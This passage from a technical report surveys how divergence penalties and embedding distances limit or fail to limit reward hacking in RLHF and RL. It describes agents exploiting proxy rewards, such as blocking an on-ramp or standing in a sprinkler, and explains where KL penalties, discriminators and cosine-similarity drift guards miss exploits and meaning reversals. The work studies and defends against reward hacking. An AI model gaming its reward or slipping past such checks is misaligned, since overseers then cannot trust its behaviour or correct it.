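If the tail fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, the KL would stay close to 10 nats at both thresholds. Chi-squared detects the exploit in the first two rows but falls along with KL in the last two, because a reward with a t⁻³ tail has finite variance and one with a t⁻¹·⁵ tail does not.

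If the new probability is t⁻⁰·⁸ instead of 10/t, the average reward grows without limit rather than stopping at 10, and the KL still goes to zero. No penalty coefficient can prevent this. In the formula for the best policy under reverse KL, the normalising number Z becomes infinite, so there is no best policy. The model behaves almost exactly like the reference on all but a tiny share of its responses. If true value is light-tailed, the model's average true value ends up no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

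They concede that training may not find these policies. With a fixed β, they think it is more likely that reward and KL both grow, which could still produce some real improvement. They worry more about a cap on KL. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, a policy under a cap gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good. Unlike the theorem, this is an informal argument about a toy model.

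The problem also affects methods that select high-scoring responses, such as quantilizers. If the reward's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, responses above a very high reward threshold are on average no better than the reference's. A cap on the density ratio still limits the harm, but stricter selection eventually stops helping.

### What the tests on reward models found

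Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were roughly normally distributed, which means light tails, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

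Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so an optimiser also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.4 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

These results are reassuring, but they cover only two fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, and later reward models may behave differently. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

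Even light-tailed errors can be harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β raises true value without limit if both the error and the true value are light-tailed, the two are independent, and true value has no ceiling. Real errors probably aren't independent of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for responses within one standard deviation of the average, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting ever-higher proxy rewards then raises average quality only to 1, because nearly all the top scores go to middling responses with large errors. (The paper, which uses this example, gives the limit as 0, but the correct value is 1.)

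A simple defence against heavy tails is to clip rewards at fixed limits. This works when extreme rewards are mistakes, but it creates a new error when they are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one if both are past the limit.

### What a limit on chi-squared guarantees

Let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the response, such as the error in the proxy reward, with average m and standard deviation σ under the reference. Its average under the new policy differs from m by

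Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x) − 1] × [c(x) − m] ≤ σ × √χ²

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square values. Here those values are √χ² for the first bracket and σ for the second. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and chi-squared is 4, the average error can rise by at most 0.4.

The inequality explains the table of heavy tails. The simplest distribution with a t⁻³ tail starts at 1 and has a variance of 0.75, so raising its average by 10 requires a chi-squared of at least 133. With a t⁻¹·⁵ tail, σ is infinite, so the inequality doesn't limit how much the average can rise.

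The Rényi divergences, a family of stricter measures, extend the guarantee. The divergence of order α averages the density ratio raised to the power α, then takes the logarithm and divides by α − 1. At order two, it equals log(1 + χ²). By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, limiting the divergence of order α also limits the average reward if the reward's absolute value raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite average. For the t⁻¹·⁵ tail, this requires an order above 3. As α grows, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and quantilizers cap that ratio.

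*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) applies this family to RLHF. It proves that for any order above 1, reward can't grow without limit at a fixed divergence if its tails are sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as t⁻³. The best policy under this penalty reweights the reference by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential of it, which reduces the influence of extreme rewards.

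### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Developers usually train a reward model on responses from the reference, so its accuracy there is no guarantee of its accuracy on the new policy's responses. Another form of Cauchy–Schwarz connects the two:

average absolute error under p ≤ √[(1 + χ²) × mean squared error under q]

Suppose the mean squared error is 0.01. A one-in-a-million response could have an error of 100 without pushing the mean squared error above 0.01. If the new policy produces this response 1% of the time, it adds 1 to the average error. The response's probability has risen ten-thousandfold, as before, giving a KL of 0.082 nats and a chi-squared of 100, so the inequality correctly allows for an average error of up to 1.005.

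*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality of this kind to modify DPO. DPO treats β log t as the reward of a response, where t is the response's density ratio. The modified method, χPO, uses β(t + log t) instead and clips extreme values. The extra t comes from adding half the chi-squared divergence to the reverse KL penalty. Chi-squared alone wouldn't work, because the slope rule that links reward to density ratio doesn't cover it.

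The next table applies the slope rule to this combined penalty. In each row, the change adds one point of reward and β is 0.1.

| Behaviour | Reference | Reverse KL | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit that earns a point | 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| A refusal that costs a point | 99% | 0.45% | 91% |
| A safety warning that costs a point | 1% | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |
| The better of two common answers | 50% | 99.995% | 99.97% |
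| A rare correct solution that earns a point | 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 0.9% |

The combined penalty lets the model adopt the better common answer but allows the exploit to become only about nine times as likely. Because compliance was rare under the reference, the penalty also preserves most of the refusals, which neither direction of KL does at this β. Like chi-squared alone, it does almost nothing to preserve the safety warning. As the last row shows, it also limits rare good solutions, because it treats them the same way as rare exploits.

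More generally, if rewards span a range R, the density ratio at the optimum can reach roughly exp(R/β) under reverse KL but only about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and a suitable β, their trained policy falls short of any comparison policy's true reward by at most

constant × √(C/n)

Here n is the number of preference pairs and C is the average density ratio of the comparison policy, which equals 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference. If C is four times as large, the same guarantee requires four times as much data. Standard DPO guarantees instead depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when a good policy is well covered.

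The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference in reward. It also assumes that the model being trained can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. The constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. The paper also proves that no method can achieve such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

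An example with four possible answers illustrates the difference. The reference policy gives half the probability to one answer, which has a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0. The remaining answer also has a true reward of 0. With n preference pairs, there is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learned reward may swap their values.

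If this happens with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the worthless rare answer gets 96% of the probability under reverse KL, and the average true reward is 0.02, far below the reference's 0.25. Under the combined penalty, that answer gets 0.5% and the average is 0.50. Raising β to 0.15 would bring the reverse KL average up to 0.47 in this case, but the paper also has a harder example in which reverse KL fails at every β.

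Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table shows how often each method won.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

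With the standard settings in the first row, the difference is well within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too low, partly because the combined penalty is stronger at the same β. The experiment therefore shows that χPO tolerates poor settings better, but not that its best result is better.

### Sensitivity to errors in the reward

Wu and colleagues analyse training in which the developer keeps collecting preferences as the policy improves. Part of their analysis is about how strongly a mistake in the reward changes the policy. With the normalising constant held fixed, a small error δ in a response's reward changes the logarithm of its probability by about

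(δ/β) × 1/(t f″(t))

where t is again the density ratio. The second factor is 1 for reverse KL, t for forward KL, and 1/(1 + 2t) for their mixture of reverse KL and chi-squared. For a response that is already ten times as likely as under the reference, the same error has 10 times the effect under forward KL as under reverse KL, and about a twentieth under the mixture.

The largest value of this factor appears as a multiplier in the bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds of training. For every divergence the theory covers, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the multiplier is below 1 for the mixture, exactly 1 for reverse KL and at least 1 for forward KL. A second algorithm samples more often where the policy is sensitive to reward errors, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. This theory doesn't cover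 pure chi-squared or total variation either. In small simulations with ten possible actions, the mixture also had a smaller shortfall than reverse KL.

This result supports chi-squared less than it seems to. Wu and colleagues measure each shortfall against the best policy under the same penalty, so a small shortfall means that training approaches that policy quickly, but it is little evidence that the policy is good. They also assume that the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers. A reward model with a permanent blind spot violates that assumption, and such blind spots are a main cause of reward hacking.

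### When the proxy is right about ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for smooth traffic as long as people drive normally. The paper defines an r-correlated proxy as a reward whose correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. An r-correlated proxy can still be wildly wrong in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches.

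The distribution of states and actions that a policy visits is its occupancy measure:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over time t of γᵗ × [1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t, otherwise 0]

The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count less. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, where μ is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same average reward under every reward function that depends only on the state and action.

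Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. Theorem 5.1 in the paper then guarantees

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with the true gain also in standard deviations, and chi-squared taken between the two occupancy measures. The proof is short. In standardised units, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus noise that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. The noise has standard deviation √(1 − r²), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far its average can move.

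Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 9, the bound is −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

The guarantee is weak for poor proxies. By Cauchy–Schwarz, G is at most √χ², and the bound is positive only if G exceeds √(1 − r²) times that limit. At r = 0.3, the policy must achieve more than 95% of the largest proxy gain possible at its chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a guaranteed improvement is not always possible. But a developer who knows r can estimate the bound after training, and a positive value is evidence that the true reward rose.

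### Penalising actions or the states they lead to

The usual RLHF penalty compares the two policies' action distributions in each state. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. The two comparisons are no longer equivalent when one action affects the next state, as in a long conversation or a task that uses tools.

Suppose a controller chooses between a slightly low and a slightly high dose of a drug. The reference policy picks the low dose 50% of the time and the new policy 55%. The KL is only 0.005 nats per decision. But after 1,000 decisions, the new policy has given about 550 low doses instead of 500, which is more than three standard deviations above the reference's average. If the patient's condition depends on the running total, the new policy will spend much of its time in states that the reference almost never reaches. The total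 KL over the 1,000 decisions is 5 nats, but a penalty on the per-step average is still very small. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar pattern in their glucose simulation. They also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a complex environment, so they estimate the density ratio with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. It minimises

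average of log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) under the new policy + average of log(1 + eᵈ) under the base policy

where d is the network's output for a given state and action. With perfect training, d is the logarithm of the density ratio, and chi-squared is the average of eᵈ − 1 under the new policy. The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between updating the discriminator and training the policy on the proxy reward minus (λ/√χ²) × eᵈ. The theory suggests setting the coefficient λ to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

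### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on five tasks. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards average speed, and an unpenalised agent learns to block the on-ramp so that cars already on the highway can go faster. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides of some decisions. In glucose control, the agent gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin than on their health. The RLHF task uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the last task, a robot on a grid waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

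The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
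| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Occupancy measures helped most clearly in glucose control. Both action penalties left the agent slightly worse than the base policy, whereas chi-squared on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. Nearly all of that improvement came from comparing states and actions rather than actions alone, because KL on states and actions did almost as well. In the pandemic task, KL on states beat every version of chi-squared. The choice between KL and chi-squared made a large difference only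 in the tomato grid.

In RLHF, where the unit of comparison makes no difference, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL scores across runs (0.27), so it gives little reason to replace KL in an ordinary chatbot. However, chi-squared was steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and worked over a wider range of coefficients.

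A real developer couldn't choose coefficients the way they were chosen for this table, because that required the true reward. The theory gives a value only if the developer knows r.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the assumption of a correlated proxy but train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with it. They solve for that reward exactly, and the quantity to maximise becomes

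r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

ORPO's bound penalises all of chi-squared, while this bound first subtracts the part that the proxy gain requires. In the example with r = 0.8, G = 1.5 and chi-squared of 4, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.375 to 0.41 standard deviations.

In practice, ORPO's discriminator also got too few updates to detect unfamiliar situations, so the agent could visit them with little penalty. In the tomato grid, the agent trained with ORPO spent 0.025% of its time in state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator longer reduced this to 0.003%, and the new method, max-min, reduced it to 0.001%.

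The next table compares true rewards in these experiments. The traffic scores are not in thousands this time, but the glucose scores are.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.8 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −799 | −11.1 | −48.3 | – | 7.96 |
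| Max-min | −750 | −11.0 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |

ORPO earned a higher true reward than max-min in three of the five tasks. In the pandemic task it fell below the reference, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Max-min is useful because it guards against poor performance if the true reward is a different one that the proxy could also stand for. With r set to 0.9 in glucose control, the two methods had similar true rewards, but the worst consistent reward was −1.7 standard deviations for max-min and −255 for ORPO.

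A variant of max-min assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and lockdown changes. It scored −9.9 in the pandemic task, the best result there, but it loses much of this advantage in worst-case tests when the true reward depends on features the designer left out. A designer can use the worst-case weights to see which features the proxy leaves open to exploitation.

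Max-min is very sensitive to r. In the tomato grid, it beat the reference's true reward of 5.96 for values of r from 0.2 to 0.6, but scored about 1 or less at 0.1 and from 0.7 upwards. Starting with a moderate value, as Liu and colleagues suggest, is risky. In their own results, max-min at r = 0.4 scored −19.2 in the pandemic task and −113.5 in glucose control, both far worse than the reference.

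A safer option is to measure the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculate the correlation. With 100 independent examples and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.71. Liu and colleagues propose using the lower end to get a more pessimistic policy, though on these tasks a lower r did not always give a safer one.

### The costs of a stronger penalty

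Chi-squared detects rare exploits because it gives so much weight to large density ratios, which also makes it hard to estimate. In the first row of the table of heavy tails, the exploit appears in one response in 1,000, with a density ratio of a billion. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing the exploit, in which case the estimate is near zero. If the exploit appears once in the sample, the estimate rises to a million.

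A chi-squared penalty on whole responses can become very large when responses are long, even when nothing is wrong. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the probability ratio for the whole response is about 190 million. The penalty therefore needs clipping or a very small coefficient. In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried coefficients a hundred times smaller than the lowest they used elsewhere.

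Discriminators avoid calculating these ratios directly but may miss rare events. Liu and colleagues' discriminators detected no unfamiliar states in glucose control or the pandemic task. There may have been none, or the networks may have missed them. The bound on a discriminator's error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

How much capability is lost depends on how good the reference policy is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that training with a penalty comes close to the highest true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good. Lowering the penalty coefficient can bring the hacking back, so the paper concludes that in its setting the reward function itself has to change.

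The outcome depends on more than the divergence and its coefficient. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resetting the reference model led to a much higher true reward at roughly the same proxy reward. Because policies with similar proxy rewards can differ in true reward, a developer comparing penalties should have people, or a stronger reward model kept out of training, score a sample of each policy's responses.

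## Using distances that take account of meaning

The f-divergences don't account for how similar two outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far probability moves between outcomes, so it can score a switch from "cat" to "kitten" lower than a switch from "cat" to "table". It requires a definition of distance between outcomes, though, and definitions based on language model embeddings often place a statement close to its opposite.

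### A three-word example

Three models describe a picture of a small cat in one word:

| | cat | kitten | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Every f-divergence gives the two new models the same score. Reverse KL, for example, is 0.7 × log 8 = 1.46 nats for both, and total variation is 0.7.

The Wasserstein distance also needs a cost matrix, which lists the distance between every pair of outcomes. Say that "cat" and "kitten" are 0.2 apart and "table" is 1 away from either. A transport plan then states how much probability goes from each reference word to each new word. Its rows must add up to the reference and its columns to the new model. This is the cheapest plan for model A:

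| From the reference | To cat | To kitten | To table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| kitten | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

Multiplying each entry by its distance and adding the results gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. No plan can give a smaller total, because "kitten" must gain 0.7 in probability and all of it has to move a distance of at least 0.2. For model B, the same reasoning gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, five times as much.

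If every pair of different words were 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance would equal the amount of probability that has to move, which is the total variation distance. Total variation therefore treats all substitutions as equally bad.

### The Sinkhorn approximation

Finding the cheapest plan is slow when there are many outcomes. In the worst case, the time grows slightly faster than the cube of their number, according to Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, and a language model can have more than 100,000 tokens. Cuturi's solution is to reward plans for being spread out:

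minimise: cost of the plan − (1/λ) × entropy of the plan

The best plan then has the form uᵢ × exp(−λ × costᵢⱼ) × vⱼ, where u and v are lists of scaling factors. A short algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows to match one distribution, then the columns to match the other, and repeating until the values converge.

A large λ gives nearly the exact distance. A very small λ gives a plan that pairs words at random, which raises model A's distance from 0.14 to 0.31. Random pairing also gives a distance of 0.21 between the reference and itself. An unchanged system may therefore score above zero, so anyone who uses a Sinkhorn distance as an alarm should measure that baseline.

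### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na et al., 2026) replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with a Sinkhorn distance between the next-token distributions of the model being trained and the reference model. The measure weights each shift of probability from one token to another by the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers the reference model uses to represent them.

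Reinforcement learning needs a penalty for each sampled token, whereas a transport plan describes a whole distribution. We can get per-token penalties by giving every token a score, where two tokens' scores can't differ by more than the distance between them. We choose the scores that maximize the average score under the new model minus the average under the reference. This maximum difference equals the Wasserstein distance. For model B, the scores are 0 for "cat" and "kitten" and 1 for "table", and the difference is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For model A, the scores are 0.2 for "kitten" and 0 for the other words, which gives 0.14.

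These token values are the dual variables of the transport problem. During training, the model's reward falls by β times the value of each token it samples. A KL penalty would instead subtract the same amount, β × log 8, for "kitten" in model A and "table" in model B.

The Sinkhorn algorithm supplies the prices at no extra cost, since each is the logarithm of a token's scaling factor divided by λ. (The paper prints this formula with a minus sign, which contradicts its own definitions and would reward deviation. Its measured penalties rise along with KL, so the slip is probably only in the text, but anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.)

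To keep the calculation small, the method stores only the distances from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treats all other tokens as infinitely far away. At each step it uses the 128 most likely tokens from each model plus the sampled one, and groups the rest together. Total training time was 2.5% longer than with KL, and peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold conversations. They compared their penalty with reverse KL and several other f-divergences, much the same set that f-DPO offers. GPT-4o judged pairs of responses to 50 prompts, and they repeated this five times:

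| Penalty | Summaries: beats reference | Summaries: beats reverse KL | Dialogue: beats reference | Dialogue: beats reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 56.4% |
| JS | 54.0% | 20.4% | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| Total variation | 36.4% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| Chi-squared | 90.4% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| Wasserstein | 92.4% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% |

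The forward KL and total variation models wrote worse summaries than the model they started from, so something probably went wrong in training. Na and colleagues subtracted these penalties from the reward, and Wang and colleagues had found forward KL and JS unstable when used that way. Reverse KL is the fairer comparison. The 61% win rate is a real advantage, since the standard error with 250 judgements is about 3 percentage points. On Gemma-7B the win rate was only 53%, which could be chance, and on a small Qwen model it was 56%. In a programming test, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 8.3% to 8.8%.

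It is less clear that the advantage comes from meaning. The Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.92 during training, so they mostly penalized the same things. Na and colleagues also compared each penalty with BERTScore, an embedding-based measure of how similar two texts are. The correlation was 0.22 for Wasserstein and 0.17 for KL on summaries, and 0.17 and 0.02 on dialogue. Wasserstein had the higher correlation on both tasks, but even 0.22 accounts for less than 5% of the variation, and BERTScore may miss whatever its embeddings miss.

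The experiments provide almost no evidence about safety. The dialogue dataset includes preferences about harmlessness, but GPT-4o was asked only which response was more helpful. Nobody tested the models on dangerous requests, or looked for reward hacking with a separate measure of true reward. One of the paper's showcase examples, a summary of a Reddit post, is also a little worrying. In the post, a driver gets revenge on a tailgater when a car park gate comes down between them. The Wasserstein model's summary says the gate went up and blocked the tailgater, and GPT-4o still preferred it. The Wasserstein penalty may not have caused this error, since the reverse KL summary also got the story wrong by inventing a minor collision. But the penalty may treat "up" and "down" as similar, and a judge that overlooks such a swap is a poor test of whether that does harm.

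### Distances between numbers

The case for Wasserstein is much stronger when the behaviour is a number, because numbers have a natural distance. Shanbhag and colleagues give a simple way to calculate it for two samples of equal size, by sorting both, pairing their values in order, and averaging the gaps between the pairs.

Suppose five reference replies are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 tokens long, and an update makes every reply longer by the same amount. The last column shows JS computed after sorting the lengths into bins of 100 tokens (51 to 150, 151 to 250 and so on).

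| Every reply grows by | Wasserstein | JS on exact lengths | JS on binned lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 5 tokens | 0.69 | 0 |
| 50 tokens | 50 tokens | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 500 tokens | 500 tokens | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On exact lengths, growth of only five tokens brings JS to its maximum. Binning the lengths hides the smallest change, and JS still can't separate the two largest. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses the same limit to explain why JS can be a poor guide for training image generators. If the distributions of generated and real images don't overlap, a small improvement leaves JS unchanged, so JS gives no direction for training. Smooth distributions behave similarly. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) plots two bell curves moving apart, and JS levels off near log 2.

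The Wasserstein distance also has the same units as the behaviour, which makes a threshold easier to discuss. In a simulation by Shanbhag and colleagues, a bug changed "Springfield" to "springfield" in the data going into a salary model, which then treated everyone as living in another town. The Wasserstein distance expressed the drift in dollars. Comparing averages would have worked there too, but it doesn't detect changes in spread. If every reply used to be 100 tokens long, and now half are empty and half are 200 tokens long, the average is unchanged but the Wasserstein distance is 100 tokens.

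The distance is still an average, however. If one reply in a thousand is 5,000 tokens longer, the score rises by 5 tokens, the same as if every reply were 5 tokens longer.

### What a Wasserstein penalty permits

That averaging is a serious problem for an overseer worried about rare harms. A change's score is the probability that moves times the distance it travels, regardless of the density ratio. If the behaviour that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred is at a distance of 1 from everything else, the change scores 0.01. A shift between two harmless phrasings from 50/50 to 90/10 scores 0.02 if they are only 0.05 apart. The rare behaviour scores higher only if its distance from everything else in the cost matrix is more than 40 times the distance between the phrasings.

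The consequences are worse in training. Consider an exact Wasserstein penalty on whole responses. A transport plan sends each reference response x to some new response y, so the training objective is the average, over the reference's responses, of

reward(y) − β × distance(x, y)

The best policy replaces each x with whichever y makes this quantity largest, and the quantity doesn't include the reference probability of y. Suppose β is 0.1, no two responses are more than 1 apart, and an exploit earns one point more than anything else. The penalty for moving to the exploit is at most 0.1 points, so the best policy uses it every time, even if its reference probability is zero. With reverse KL at the same β, an exploit with a reference probability of one in a million reached 2.2% of responses, and one with a reference probability of zero stayed at zero.

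The unit of distance is arbitrary, so a developer could raise β until the penalty outweighs the exploit's reward, but that requires knowing roughly how large the reward is. Sinkhorn smoothing makes the choice less abrupt, but it doesn't make the penalty depend on the reference probability of y again. Cohen and colleagues proved that total variation has this same weakness. A better cost matrix only helps if it puts the exploit far from ordinary behaviour. In principle, the infinite distances in Na and colleagues' method do this for unrelated tokens, but not for a bad token that is a near neighbour of a good one.

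A small Wasserstein distance guarantees less than a small KL. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, when the distances between outputs are bounded, the Wasserstein distance goes to zero whenever KL, JS or total variation does, but that the converse is false. If "approve" and "disapprove" are 0.05 apart, a model that switches from always approving to always disapproving has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.05 from its original behavior, although the total variation is 1.

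### When opposites are neighbours

Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses the sentences "The water is hot" and "the water is cold" to explain why standard embeddings place "hot" near "cold". The problem extends to the token embeddings inside language models, the kind that Wasserstein Policy Regularization uses to measure how far apart tokens are. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) notes that opposites often fall into the same cluster in these embeddings.

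The models do encode the missing information, so the problem is treating closeness between embeddings as agreement. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared pairs of synonyms and antonyms in three language models. Cosine similarity, the usual score for how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, barely distinguished them in most layers. But a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B recognised antonyms with up to 98% accuracy.

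Embeddings of whole sentences have the same problem. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". One popular model gave this sentence a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. Across the models tested, the embeddings put a sentence nearer to its negation than to its paraphrase about 23% of the time, even when people had rated the sentence and its paraphrase as close to equivalent.

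Embedding distances also capture differences between numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer nearer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

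The most direct evidence for oversight comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), which audited a drift guard in a working system. The guard was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction changed meaning, using a cosine similarity below 0.60 as the trigger. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. It was especially bad at ranking rewrites that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should". It raised no false alarms on 15 faithful rewrites, but only because it approved every rewrite in the test.

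Some of this reflects how people write test cases. A reversal usually changes a word or two, while a paraphrase changes most of them, so sensitivity to wording can look like blindness to meaning. Frias also built sets in which reversals and paraphrases kept the same amount of the original wording. On these sets, the two best embedding models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, but the deployed model was near chance on the wider matched set. An overseer can't control how much wording real rewrites keep, though, and using one of the best models didn't fix the guard. The audit is small, with ten pairs in each cell of the matched design and one deployed system, so the exact percentages matter less than the 0 out of 56.

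### Choosing and testing a cost function

The easiest cost function to defend is one that already exists, such as tokens for length or dollars for spending. For kinds of behaviour, an overseer can sort responses into categories and write the cost matrix by hand. Suppose the two harmless phrasings are 1 apart and a harmful answer is 100 away from both. The phrasing shift from 50/50 to 90/10 then scores 0.4, and the harmful answer's rise to one in a hundred scores 1.0, so the harmful change now ranks as the larger deviation. The matrix can also be asymmetric, with a higher value for moving towards harm than for moving away from it, but the result is then no longer a true distance. These category-based scores depend on a classifier that puts responses in the right categories.

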